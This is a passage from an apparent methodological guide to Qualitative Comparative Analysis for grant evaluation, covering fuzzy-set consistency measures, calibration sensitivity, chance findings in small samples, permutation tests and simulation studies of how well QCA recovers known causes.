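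The formula makes the scores look more exact than the judgement behind them, which Rutten calls "spurious specificity". In his example, a person's score in the set of rich people rises by 0.1 for every £1,000 of monthly income, so going from £1,000 to £2,000 counts the same as going from £7,000 to £8,000. But the first increase may free someone from relying on food banks, while the second buys a slightly better BMW. The direct method spaces its scores unevenly, but the spacing comes from a formula rather than from what the differences mean. It raises the score almost twice as much between five uses and ten as between ten and twenty, though nothing about research justifies that difference.

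### Consistency and coverage with fuzzy scores

With fuzzy sets, a combination is sufficient if no grant belongs to it more than it belongs to the outcome. Let x be a grant's membership in the combination and y its membership in the outcome. The formulas are:

- consistency = sum of min(x, y) / sum of x
- coverage = sum of min(x, y) / sum of y

For a test of necessity, the two fractions swap names, as they do with crisp sets. Here are five invented grants:

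| Grant | x | y | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Consistency is 2.4/2.6, or 0.92, which is well above the usual thresholds, and coverage is 2.4/3.0, or 0.80. Yet grant 3 is a counterexample, because it has the combination (0.6) but did not succeed (0.4). It lowers consistency only slightly because the formula deducts only the 0.2 by which x exceeds y. If the evaluator rounded every score to 0 or 1, three grants would have the combination and two of them would have succeeded, so consistency would be 0.67.

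Many more truth-table rows reach the conventional minimum of 0.75 with fuzzy scores than with crisp ones, although some methodologists have argued that fuzzy sets give the stricter test because they contain more information. In *The choice between crisp and fuzzy sets in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Rohlfing (2020) recalculated 267 rows from ten published studies with crisp scores. Eighty-six rows reached the minimum only with fuzzy scores, and four only with crisp scores. Among rows that reached it with both, the crisp score was higher in 76 and the fuzzy score in eight, so neither version is stricter in general.

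Rohlfing advises researchers who find nothing with one type of set to try the other, as long as they report both attempts and call the second exploratory. That seems reasonable for generating ideas, but it gives a funder two chances to find a pattern, so one that appears only on the second attempt deserves less trust.

### When non-members raise the score

A row can also pass because of grants that don't belong to it. Suppose a row has one member, with x at 0.6 and y at 0.4, so the grant failed. The row's consistency is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If we add ten failed grants that belong to other rows, each with x at 0.1 and y at 0.2, each adds 0.1 to both sums. Consistency rises to 1.4/1.6, or 0.88, and the row passes as sufficient for success even though all eleven grants failed.

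Something similar happened with real data on how national parliaments control EU affairs. Rohlfing's (2016) blog post *Curiosities of QCA* described a row with a consistency of 0.78, even though its only member, the Czech Republic, did not have the outcome. The original study used a higher threshold, so the row caused no problem there. Rohlfing suggested that for such rows, both the fuzzy consistency and the crisp consistency of the row's own members should pass a threshold.

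Another remedy is the PRI, or proportional reduction in inconsistency. It addresses an odd feature of fuzzy scores, which is that one grant can support two opposite claims. Grant 4 has x at 0.3 and y at 0.6, so its membership in failure is 0.4. Since 0.3 is below both 0.6 and 0.4, the grant counts as fully consistent with the combination being sufficient for success and also with it being sufficient for failure. The PRI subtracts this shared support from both parts of the fraction:

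PRI = (sum of min(x, y) − sum of min(x, y, 1 − y)) / (sum of x − sum of min(x, y, 1 − y))

| Grant | x | y | 1 − y | min(x, y, 1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 1.0, so the PRI is (2.4 − 1.0) / (2.6 − 1.0), or 0.875. Grants 4 and 5 don't affect it, because the formula subtracts whatever they add to each sum. The PRI for failure is 0.125, so the two PRIs add up to 1, whereas the ordinary consistencies, 0.92 for success and 0.46 for failure, add up to 1.38.

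The PRI is exactly 0 for the row with eleven failed grants, which makes the problem clear. It is less helpful for the five grants, where a PRI of 0.875 looks good even though grant 3 contradicts the claim. No summary score can therefore replace checking which members of a row failed.

### The cases that consistency leaves out

In *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods* (2024), the philosopher Luna De Souter makes a different complaint, arguing that consistency leaves out cases with neither the combination nor the outcome, which are also evidence.

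Her example is an invented company with 211 employees. Of the 110 who fit a certain explanation of motivation, 100 are motivated, so the explanation has a consistency of 0.91. But 100 of the 101 employees who don't fit it are motivated too. Almost everyone is motivated, so the explanation adds nothing. A second company is identical except that 100 employees, instead of one, neither fit the explanation nor are motivated. Consistency is still 0.91, although the evidence for the explanation is much stronger.

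De Souter's remedy uses a rule of logic called contraposition: "if X, then Y" means the same as "if not Y, then not X". She therefore proposes two extra measures:

- Contrapositive consistency is the share of cases without the outcome that also lacked the combination. It is a second test of sufficiency.
- Contrapositive coverage is the share of cases without the combination that also lacked the outcome. It is a second test of necessity.

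Contrapositive consistency is 1/11, or 0.09, in the first company and 100/110, or 0.91, in the second. For fuzzy sets, the formulas are the same as before with 1 − x and 1 − y in place of x and y. The five grants have a contrapositive consistency of 1.8/2.0, or 0.90, and a contrapositive coverage of 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

This could matter a good deal for a funder that defines success generously. If 27 of 30 grants count as successful, almost any feature will have a consistency of about 0.9. De Souter recommends setting the consistency threshold slightly above the share of cases with the outcome, which is 0.9 here.

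De Souter tested the measures on data from 50,000 randomly generated causal structures. The data were crisp, with noise and missing configurations, and 60% to 90% of cases had the outcome. She analysed them with Coincidence Analysis, Baumgartner's alternative to QCA. When the share of cases with the outcome was at least as high as the consistency threshold, models that also met the thresholds on both new measures were nearly always free of false causes. But in many settings few runs produced such a model, and many correct models failed the new tests. A low contrapositive score is therefore a warning, and De Souter doesn't treat it as a reason to discard a model.

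Not everyone agrees that cases with neither the combination nor the outcome are evidence about sufficiency. Ragin thought it common sense that they are less relevant to a claim of sufficiency than cases with both. Rutten goes further and holds that they can't support or contradict the claim. De Souter's example is a good answer to this, because the two companies differ only in such cases, and the funder can see from them whether success was ever in doubt. But the new measure, contrapositive consistency, depends only on the failures, which is a weakness in small portfolios. With three failures, rescoring one can move it by a third.

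*New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis* (De Souter and Baumgartner, 2025) extended the criticism to data in which causes or outcomes are very rare as well as very common. In April 2025, the University of Bergen announced that the software for Coincidence Analysis offers six additional measures, including the two contrapositive ones.

### How much small calibration changes matter

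All these measures take the membership scores as given. In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015) asked what happens when the scores are slightly off. They pointed out that experts could hardly name the exact income at which a country becomes rich. In 2005, ten countries had a GDP per person within 10% of the world mean, and twelve within 10% of the median.

They reran three published fuzzy-set studies. For two of them, they drew 100 random pairs of consistency cut-offs and moved the crossover 100 times for each pair, making 10,000 runs. They did this with random shifts of up to 1%, 2.5% and 5%. The third study, on EU states, had no crossover to move, so they multiplied its membership scores by random factors of the same size.

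In a separate test, they added a condition made of random numbers to each study and counted how often it appeared in the results.

| Study | Effect of calibration changes | Results that included the random condition |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare spending in South Korea | The number of different solutions more than doubled at 2.5% | 75.2% |
| Trade reform under 61 Latin American governments | Little change up to 5% with cut-offs above 0.50, but changes from 1% with lower ones | 99% |
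| Support for a common foreign policy in 15 EU states | Stable at 1%, some changes at 2.5%, widespread changes at 5%, especially with cut-offs of about 0.80 or below | 100% |

The cut-offs mattered too. In the Latin American study, raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.77 brought weak economic growth into the result.

These worrying figures overstate the danger for a careful evaluator, because Krogslund and colleagues drew the cut-offs from the whole range between 0 and 1. If the draws were even, only about one pair in sixteen would have had both cut-offs at 0.75 or above. The Latin American results held up well under calibration changes at any cut-off an evaluator would normally use. Skaaning (2011) had also found little sensitivity in practice, although Krogslund and colleagues object that the study tried only a few widely spaced values.

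The QCA methodologists Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa give a partial reply in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016). They object that this test and similar ones count every change in a solution as a failure, even when the old and new solutions are compatible. For example, if a solution changes from "E and M" to "E and M, or M and F", the new solution keeps the original route and adds another. In the Korean data, one change of cut-off added high unemployment to a combination of an ageing population and high GDP, which is compatible by their definition.

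The objection is fair, but the problem remains. Another solution for the same Korean data combined an ageing population and high GDP with the absence of high unemployment. Two advisers who relied on different solutions would contradict each other. Thiem and colleagues also worked with crisp sets and did not rerun the calibration tests, so their reply doesn't show how many of the changes were harmless.

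Small changes in calibration usually have no effect on the solution but sometimes have a large one, because they can alter the solution only by first altering the truth table. This can happen when a grant crosses 0.5 on a condition and moves to another row, or when a row's consistency crosses the threshold. In a portfolio of twelve grants, most rows have one to three members, so moving one grant can empty a row.

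Krogslund and colleagues asked researchers to show the results of fuzzy-set QCA for many settings before arguing for the setting they prefer. They did not recommend giving up the method. With a small grant set, this check takes little work. The evaluator can list every grant that scores close to 0.5, move each score to the other side of 0.5 in turn, and report which findings stay the same.

### When fuzzy scores help a small set of grants

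Fuzzy scores are most useful when near misses differ from complete failures and the files have enough detail to tell them apart. Suppose a row has three grants, each with a membership of 0.9, and two were great successes, with y at 0.9 or more. If the third had nine outside uses, its outcome score is 0.43 and the three together have a consistency of 0.83. If nobody used its work, its score is 0.05 and the consistency is 0.69. A crisp analysis gives 0.67 in both cases. With a threshold of 0.80, the row passes the fuzzy analysis if the third grant was a near miss and fails if it was a complete failure, which many funders would think right.

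This only works if the count is a meaningful measure of success. Nine uses by independent teams may well be close to success, while nine citations, five of them from the grantee's former colleagues, may not be, yet both would score 0.43. Similarly, one programme officer's impression of how experienced a lead was might support four levels, but not a distinction between 0.68 and 0.71.

Some conditions, such as whether a grant paid for computing, don't come in degrees. These should stay crisp, and QCA allows crisp and fuzzy conditions in the same analysis. In a review of 26 articles from 2016, Rohlfing found that 17 gave no reason for their choice of set type.

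Rutten proposes a compromise that would suit many small portfolios. The evaluator grades each case in words, such as "somewhat", "moderately", "considerably" and "fully", with a written definition for each grade. The calculation uses only crisp scores, and normally "considerably" is the lowest grade that counts as meeting the condition. The evaluator can move this threshold and rerun the analysis, for example to see whether at least moderate mentoring was necessary for success. The evaluator can still use the grades when returning to the files, and doesn't have to decide whether "considerably" is worth 0.6 or 0.7.

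## Tests on random data: when a pattern appears by chance

Even if an evaluator scores every grant correctly, a configuration can look successful because its few grants happened to go well. The risk depends on the number of grants, the number of conditions and how common success is. Most published minimums for QCA account only for the number of cases.

### What the published minimums are for

Befani gives a minimum of three to five cases, but the summary of her guide gives three. She also finds it hard to imagine QCA fulfilling its potential with three or fewer. Workshop slides from EBA (2016), the Swedish expert group that published the guide, similarly describe QCA as offering "most value over 3-5 cases". These figures mark the point at which comparing cases can add something to studying one case, but having that many cases does not protect against patterns that appear by chance.

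Rubinson and Ragin explain that researchers with 10 to 50 cases, the usual range for qualitative comparative analysis, often have too many to keep every comparison in their heads but too few for most conventional statistics. They also allow smaller and larger sets. The evaluation textbook *Mixed Methods and Cross-Cutting Approaches* also gives 10 to 50 as the range for which Ragin developed the method. A study of 15 grants falls within this range whether the evaluator uses three conditions or ten, although ten conditions make 1,024 possible truth table rows.

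In 2016 slides for Be-cause Health, a Belgian health network, Benoît Rihoux, who helped to develop QCA, suggests using about ten cases or more, with at least three per condition. He considers it better still to have 2 to the power of the number of conditions, which gives an average of one case per row of the truth table. For six conditions, the first rule gives a minimum of 18 cases and the second gives 64.

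### How often coin tosses produce a clean table

A row with only one grant can't be contradictory. With enough conditions, every grant has a row to itself, and the truth table has no contradictions whatever the outcomes were.

To see how easily this happens, suppose each grant's outcome is a coin toss. In a row with three grants, the first can have either outcome, and each of the other two has a one in two chance of matching it. A row with g grants is therefore free of contradictions with probability (1/2)^(g − 1). Multiplying across all the occupied rows gives:

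chance of no contradictory row = 2^(occupied rows − cases)

The twelve invented grants filled seven rows without a contradiction. If coin tosses had decided each grant's outcome, the probability of this would be 2^(7 − 12), or about 3%, so luck is a possible but weak explanation.

Before the evaluator knows which rows the grants will fill, the number of occupied rows is also random. The formula then uses an average over the possibilities:

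chance of no contradictory row = 2^(−cases) × expected value of 2^(occupied rows)

If all configurations are equally likely, 20 grants give these results:

| Conditions | Possible rows | Chance that no row is contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 64 | 23% |
| 8 | 256 | 69% |

With eight conditions, an evaluator would get a clean table from meaningless data more than two-thirds of the time. Every row of this table has the same number of grants, so a count such as "20 cases" is by itself a poor guide to whether a study is large enough.

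The calculation assumes that half the grants succeed, that grants spread evenly over the configurations and that their outcomes are independent. Real portfolios depart from all three assumptions:

- **Success rate.** If 80% of grants succeed, two grants in a row are more likely to agree by luck. With 20 grants and six conditions, the chance of a clean table rises from 23% to about 41%.
- **Clustering.** Even spreading would put the 20 grants in about 17 of the 64 rows on average. If they cluster in 12 rows, the chance falls to 2^(12 − 20), or 0.4%, because more grants have to agree with one another. Clustering therefore makes a clean table more impressive, although it also leaves more empty rows.
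- **Independence.** Suppose the 20 grants are really ten projects that each received a second grant, with the same configuration and the same outcome. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the chance of a clean table with six conditions is about 70%.

The last problem is easy to miss in a grant database, where a renewal usually has its own row.

### Marx and Dusa's benchmarks

Marx and Dusa (2011), in *Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification*, used simulation to test whether crisp-set QCA produces contradictions and low consistency when the evaluator has chosen the wrong conditions. According to Befani, who reprints their results, they generated millions of random truth tables and counted how many had at least one contradictory row. The formula above agrees closely with their figures. For 20 cases,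 they found contradictions in 78% of random tables with six conditions and 30% with eight.

They suggested using QCA only when at least 90% of random tables of the same size would contain a contradiction. Their results imply the following minimums:

| Conditions | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 25 |
| 7 | 34 |
| 8 | 49 |
| 9 or 10 | more than 50 |

This sets a maximum number of conditions as well as a minimum number of cases. With 50 cases and ten conditions, only 43% of random tables contained a contradiction. The median published application in the 2012 survey had 22 cases and six conditions. A study of that size would also miss the benchmark, with contradictions in 84% of random tables.

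Rihoux's rule of three cases per condition protects less well against chance patterns as the number of conditions grows. In the same simulations, 11% of random tables were clean with nine cases and three conditions, 29% with 18 and six, and 57% with 24 and eight. His stricter rule is much safer for large tables, but for three conditions it requires only eight cases, one fewer than the first rule.

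The benchmark protects against chance findings when evaluators stop and rethink the analysis after finding any contradictory row. Many evaluators instead set those rows aside and continue with the others, in which case a much larger share of random datasets would produce a finding.

### One lucky row is enough

The twelve grants occupied seven rows, of which one held three grants, three held two and three held one. If their outcomes were coin tosses, the chance that at least one row contained only successes would be 95%. One such row is enough for the software to return a solution, so the evaluator could usually find a configuration that "always" succeeded. The chance that no row mixed successes and failures would be only 3%.

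Ignoring rows with few grants makes a spurious finding much less likely. Requiring at least two grants per row lowers the chance from 95% to 63%. Requiring at least three lowers it to 12.5%, but leaves only one row and discards nine of the twelve grants.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued that QCA's procedures don't rule out the possibility that "the observations are all a random matter". He proposed shuffling the values in a real data set and checking whether the method still returned a result. Defenders of QCA replied that the usual consistency thresholds would filter out random patterns.

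Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested QCA on about 2.5 million simulated crisp data sets. The data sets had 10 to 60 cases and one to six conditions, and the features occurred with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They varied the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 and the minimum number of cases per truth table row from one to six. Any solution counted as spurious because the data were random.

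Requiring a minimum number of cases per row was the most effective safeguard. Each additional required case cut the odds of a spurious result by about half. The consistency threshold worked well only when success was rare. With a 10% success rate, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced the predicted chance of a spurious result from 50% to 20%. With a 90% success rate, the same change made spurious results slightly more common. Gibson and Vann's explanation is that every row passes a low threshold, so the software has nothing to distinguish and returns no solution, while a higher threshold keeps the rows that did best by chance.

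Each additional case also raised the odds of a spurious result by about 3%, because a larger data set has more rows that meet a fixed minimum size, and each of those rows could produce a finding by chance. An evaluator with a larger portfolio should therefore set a higher minimum.

Gibson and Vann also report that conservative solutions were much less likely to be spurious than parsimonious ones, by 25% to 85% with seven conditions. This is puzzling, because one passing row should be enough to produce either kind of solution, and they say they simulated fewer than seven conditions. Choosing a solution type on this basis would be unwise.

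### Necessary conditions that mean nothing

A condition can also look necessary by luck, especially if most grants have it. Suppose there are N grants, of which m have the condition and s succeed. If the successes fall at random, there are C(N, s) ways to choose which grants succeed, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to pick s items from N. In C(m, s) of these, every success has the condition. So:

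chance of a spurious necessary condition = C(m, s) / C(N, s)

If 16 of 20 grants had a written work plan and four of the 20 succeeded, there would be a 38% chance that all four successes had a plan by luck alone. With ten successes, the chance that all ten had one would be only 4%. The number of successes matters more here than the size of the portfolio.

On this test, Befani's six water projects give hardly any support to the claim that spare parts are necessary for success. Five of the projects had spare parts and four succeeded. If the successes had fallen at random among the six, the chance that all four had spare parts would be C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or one in three. Clear responsibilities were equally common, and the chance that at least one of the two conditions looked necessary would be 60%.

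Befani's own test treats the presence of the condition in each case as a coin toss. On her figures, perfect consistency becomes statistically significant at the conventional 5% level with six cases. A consistency of 0.75 requires more cases, because it would arise by chance 14.5% of the time with eight cases and 3.8% with 16.

The minimum of six cases works only if about half of all cases have the condition. In the work-plan example, six successes would all have had a plan by chance 21% of the time. Befani also estimates a 97% probability that a relation is real after perfect consistency in six cases, assuming it was equally likely to be real or random at the start. If only one in ten of the conditions an evaluator tries is real, the probability falls to 78%. The share of real conditions may be even lower for a funder that tries every field in its database.

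A similar formula applies to sufficiency. If m grants share a configuration, the chance that they all succeed by luck is C(s, m) / C(N, m). For the three grants in row 111 of the invented portfolio, this is C(7, 3) / C(12, 3), or 16%.

### Testing a particular result

General benchmarks don't account for a study's success rate or how its grants cluster. Two methods use the study's own data, but they test different things.

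Gibson and Vann ask how often QCA would find any result in random data. Their software generates 2,000 random data sets with the same number of cases and conditions as the study, and each feature is as common as in the real data. It then runs QCA on each data set with the evaluator's thresholds.

They tried this on 67 counties in Florida, 19 of which had held a rally of the conservative Tea Party movement in 2009 or 2010. The five conditions included whether the county had voted Republican and whether it had many college graduates. With a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one county per row, QCA found three combinations that led to rallies, each with perfect consistency. But 94% of the random data sets also produced a result.

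Gibson and Vann then raised the thresholds to 0.90 and three counties per row. One combination survived, describing counties that had not voted Republican and had many graduates, a large Black population, low unemployment and few Evangelicals. It covered six of the 19 counties with rallies. Only 6% of random data sets now produced any combination, although Gibson and Vann describe the result in the text as non-spurious at the 0.01 level.

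The 94% is the share of random data sets that returned some solution, however small, not the probability that the three combinations were due to luck. The evidence for the surviving combination is stronger than the 6% suggests, because all six counties with it held rallies. If the 19 counties with rallies had been randomly distributed among the 67, the chance that all six would have held rallies is C(19, 6) / C(67, 6), or about 0.03%. Multiplying this by 32 to allow for every possible row still gives less than 1%.

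The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's test works more like this last calculation. In Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, the question is how often luck would produce a consistency as high as the one observed. The fuzzy-set version has four steps:

1. Calculate the consistency of a configuration in the real data.
2. Keep every case's conditions as they are, but shuffle the outcomes among the cases.
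3. Recalculate the consistency, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count the share of shuffles with a consistency at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

*fsQCApermTest*, a later copy of the *QCAfalsePositive* software, runs 10,000 shuffles by default, according to its documentation. The original package used a simpler binomial test for crisp sets (RDocumentation, 2015).

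The evaluator also has to allow for the number of configurations tested. If a truth table has 20 rows and none of them matters, on average one will still reach the 5% significance level by chance. By default, the software applies the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. When Braumoeller re-examined a study of why protests succeeded in some countries during the Arab Spring, he found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

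Gibson and Vann object that he concentrates on consistency, because they consider a minimum number of cases per row a stronger safeguard. They also prefer to randomize each condition separately, while his test keeps the observed configurations fixed. His approach seems better for a grant portfolio. If programme staff mostly gave mentors to newcomers, that pattern is a fact about the portfolio, and random data without it would spread over more rows than the real grants do.

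Testing the twelve grants row by row misses a pattern that appears when the rows are combined, because each row contains so few grants. Row 111 has a p-value of 16%, and the two other successful rows, with two grants each, have p-values of 32%, so none is close to significant even before any correction. Yet all seven successful grants had a mentor and none of the failures did, which would happen by luck in only one of 792 arrangements. Three conditions can form 26 combinations, since each can be present, absent or ignored, but they can't all be ignored. Multiplying the 1-in-792 probability by 26 gives 3.3%, so the mentor finding is still significant at the 5% level.

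That 3.3% covers only the three conditions in the analysis. Suppose the funder had started with six features and tried all 20 possible sets of three. If all the features and outcomes were coin tosses, each set would have about a 2.5% chance of giving a clean table with twelve grants. An evaluator could therefore expect about one clean table for every two portfolios analysed, and none of the corrections above would help unless the evaluator disclosed the other attempts.

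### When real patterns fail the test

Stricter thresholds reduce the risk of accepting a pattern that arose by chance, but they also make it easier to miss real patterns. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a pattern of a given strength when the pattern exists.

Suppose half of all grants succeed, but 90% of those with one particular configuration do. With four such grants, a test at the 5% level has zero power, because even four successes would occur by chance 6% of the time. With five grants, all five must succeed to pass the test, and the power is 59%. With ten, nine successes are enough, and the power is 74%.

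Correcting for the number of rows makes this harder. If the evaluator tests eight rows, the most promising one needs a p-value below 0.6%. That requires at least eight grants in the row, all of them successful, and the power is then only 43%, so the test would miss the pattern more often than not. Three conditions give eight rows, so a funder would need 64 grants to have eight in every row.

In *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Rohlfing (2018) developed a way to estimate power by shuffling data, as a companion to Braumoeller's test. In his simulations, power ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the number of cases and the strength of the relation. When he applied the method to 63 truth-table analyses, about half had low power even under the most favourable assumptions.

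Missing a row in QCA often does more damage than missing an effect in other methods, because it can change the rest of the solution. For example, one extra failure in row 111 made inexperience look like a cause of success. Rohlfing warns that wrongly excluding rows can lead to invalid solutions. He recommends calculating the required number of cases before the analysis. A funder could do this once it knows its conditions and roughly how many grants fall in each row.

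### The case against case-to-condition benchmarks

Some methodologists think these worries are mistaken. In *Navigating the complexities of qualitative comparative analysis* (2014), Alrik Thiem argued that the number of cases is irrelevant to whether a researcher should choose QCA. Mkrtchyan and Thiem go further in *A Phantom Menace*, arguing that researchers needn't worry about random data and that Marx and Dusa's benchmarks "do not prevent but force" QCA to make causal errors.

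Their main argument is that random processes can duplicate any data set that a real causal structure produces. The table of twelve grants could have come from a world in which mentors matter, or from coin tosses that happened to produce the same results. QCA would have to give the same answer in both cases because the tables would be identical. Neither QCA, regression nor any other method that uses only the table can distinguish the two cases.

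QCA gives the same result for two identical tables even if one arose by chance, so finding patterns in random data doesn't make it defective. A significance test can't tell identical tables apart either, but it estimates how often chance would produce such a table. A clean table of 20 grants, meaning one with no contradictory rows, arises by chance 0.4% of the time with four conditions and 69% of the time with eight. That difference matters to a funder deciding how much to trust the result.

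The objection that benchmarks force errors is more persuasive. An evaluator with too few cases can meet the benchmark only by dropping conditions, and may drop one that matters. Suppose the evaluator of the twelve grants wants a wider safety margin and leaves out mentors. Three of the four remaining rows now contain both successes and failures, and none reaches a consistency of 0.75 for success. The fourth row contains only one grant, which had neither an experienced lead nor long funding and failed. QCA would therefore treat lacking both as sufficient for failure. Leaving out mentors improves the ratio of cases to conditions, but the analysis then misses the lack of a mentor, which explained every failure in the full data.

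The benchmark would have given some warning here, since three mixed rows suggest that a condition is missing. But an evaluator who had already reached the limit on conditions could not have added it. When a condition has good support from earlier research, it makes more sense to keep it and report that the resulting table could easily arise by chance than to remove it to improve the ratio.

Rubinson and Ragin view QCA as descriptive, which gives another reply to the worry about chance. QCA doesn't infer a population's characteristics from a sample, so it can study any set of cases, however the researcher chose them. Befani likewise compares findings from a complete population to descriptive statistics, and knew of no QCA study that had selected its cases at random. A funder that analyses all its closed grants has no sampling error, and it needs no significance test to record that every mentored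 grant succeeded.

Few funders would commission an evaluation only to describe past grants. They want to know whom to fund next, and the data don't include future grants. Even in a complete portfolio, some grants succeed because a rival team gave up or a company happened to need the result that month. A description of past grants will include this luck, and anyone who bases advice on it will be assuming that the luck will recur.

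Marx and Dusa's figures are therefore most useful as a quick check before the work begins. With 15 grants and eight conditions, for example, 81% of random tables would have no contradictions, so the evaluator should expect to learn little from a table without any. Once the data are collected, a better test is to keep each grant's conditions, shuffle the outcomes and repeat the whole analysis, including any search through alternative conditions and thresholds. The smaller the share of shuffles that produce a result as strong as the real one, the more seriously the funder should take that result. This test can't show whether the solution identifies the right causes, which requires simulations with a known causal model.

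## Tests with a known answer: how many cases recover the true combination

An evaluator can't use real grants to check whether QCA finds the true causes of success, because nobody knows what those causes are. Methodologists instead invent a rule for what causes success, generate cases that follow it, and check whether QCA recovers the rule.

Suppose the rule is that a grant succeeds if it has an experienced lead (E) and a mentor (M), or if it has a year or more of funding (F) and a partner in industry (P). A test would then go like this:

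1. The researcher lists the 16 configurations of the four conditions and uses the rule to give each one its outcome. Seven of them succeed.
2. The computer draws a set number of grants, say 20, at random from the 16 configurations.
3. To study the effect of mistakes, the computer makes a few grants break the rule.
4. QCA analyses the grants without access to the rule.
5. The researcher compares the solution with "E and M, or F and P".

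The computer repeats this many times, because a single draw may be unusually easy or hard.

### Early tests and a reply to them

Simon Hug's *How Inductive Use and Measurement Error Lead to Problematic Inference* (2013) started from real data on 16 rich democracies, seven of which had generous welfare states. QCA found two combinations of conditions that led to generosity. Both included strong unions and a corporatist system, in which unions and employers bargain collectively over economic policy. One added a strong left party and the other a socially homogeneous population. Hug treated these two combinations as the right answer, reversed the outcome of one country at a time, and counted how often the answer changed.

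It changed for four of the 16 countries. When he reversed two outcomes at once, his text says that the answer changed in just over 60% of runs, but his table of results implies 82.5%. The consistency threshold probably matters here, and the effect is easy to work out by hand. As Thiem and colleagues point out, the conservative solution depends only on which truth-table rows count as successes. Recounting Hug's 16 countries on that basis gives:

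| Consistency threshold | Answer changes with one wrong outcome | Answer changes with two wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 64 of 120 pairs (53%) |
| 1.0 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 99 of 120 pairs (83%) |

The difference comes mostly from Austria and the four Nordic countries, which share a row. If one of the five has the wrong outcome, the row's consistency is 0.80, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

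One wrong outcome in 16 is a plausible error rate. Hug cites a survey in which about 10% of respondents misreported whether they had changed jobs. Thiem and colleagues also found that Hug had mistyped two outcomes in his own data, those for Germany and the Netherlands. The errors made no difference because both countries share a row with Switzerland, and with the correct values the row would still have had a consistency of only 0.67.

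Lucas and Szatrowski (2014) tested QCA on invented data with a known rule and sharply criticised its performance. Rohlfing (2015), in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, objected that they had relied on one-off simulations, in which a data set may favour or hurt QCA by chance.

Baumgartner and Thiem argued in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* that all earlier tests of this kind were defective. Their main objection was that the critics had counted every difference between the solution and the rule as a failure, even though an incomplete solution can be correct. If the rule is "E and M, or F and P" and QCA returns only "E and M", the solution omits a route but contains nothing false. On their definition, even "E, or F" is correct, because it includes one true cause from each route. "E, or M" is wrong, because it puts two parts of the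 same route on separate routes.

This reply answers some of Hug's results. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong outcome for Ireland or Belgium only removes one of the two routes. A wrong outcome for Japan or New Zealand is more harmful because it adds a false route, which for New Zealand is strong unions without any of the other three conditions. The number of harmful errors therefore falls from four in 16 to two. With a threshold of 1.0, it falls only from nine to seven, because an error in any of the five countries that share a row makes the absence of a left party look like a cause.

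### A scoring system that accepts the reply

Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, designed his tests to meet these objections. He used the same causal rule as Baumgartner and Thiem, with four yes-or-no conditions and one outcome. He also used Thiem's software and the parsimonious solution, the type that Baumgartner and Thiem defend. He generated hundreds of thousands of data sets and gave each solution two main scores:

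- Wrongness is the share of the solution's causal claims that are false.
- Completeness is the share of the rule's causal claims that the solution contains.

A "claim" here is the solution itself or any simpler version made by deleting parts of it. "E and M" therefore makes three claims: E, M, and "E and M". The invented grant rule makes 15. Suppose C stands for a computing budget, which has no effect under that rule. Three possible solutions would score as follows:

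| Solution | Wrongness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| E and M, or F and P | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| E and M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| E and M, or F and C | 8 of 15 (53%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last solution contains three real causes and one false one, yet more than half of its claims are false, because C appears in most of the simpler versions. A wrongness of 30% may therefore mean that a typical solution has less than one false condition, or that many solutions have none and some are badly wrong. It doesn't mean that 30% of the conditions in a solution are irrelevant.

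### How many cases the full rule needs

Arel-Bundock varied the sample size from 20 to 300 cases. All 16 configurations were equally likely in the favourable setting, while random weights made some much more common than others in the more realistic one.

Even in the favourable setting, QCA was unlikely to recover the whole rule from fewer than about 70 cases. With uneven configurations, it typically needed more than 300. The consistency threshold does not affect these figures when no case breaks the rule, because every row then has a consistency of 0 or 1. Bad observations lowered completeness substantially with a threshold of 1.0, but not with 0.75.

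Most of this is a matter of filling the truth table. If all 16 configurations are equally likely, the chances are:

| Cases | Average number of rows filled | Chance that all 16 are filled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.6 | 0.04% |
| 50 | 15.4 | 50% |
| 70 | 15.8 | 84% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 97.5% |

The last few rows take many cases to fill because most new cases land in rows that already have some. The number of cases needed rises sharply with each extra condition. Even with no clustering, filling every row takes an average of 22 cases with three conditions, 54 with four and 304 with six.

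Most published studies have fewer cases than a four-condition rule needs even in ideal circumstances. Arel-Bundock collected 199 articles that used QCA between 2016 and 2019. A quarter had fewer than 25 cases and half had fewer than 63. The routes these studies report could still be correct, but a funder shouldn't read a missing route as evidence that the route doesn't exist.

### What a few bad cases do

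To study errors, Arel-Bundock added up to three observations that broke the rule. The share of false claims rose quickly:

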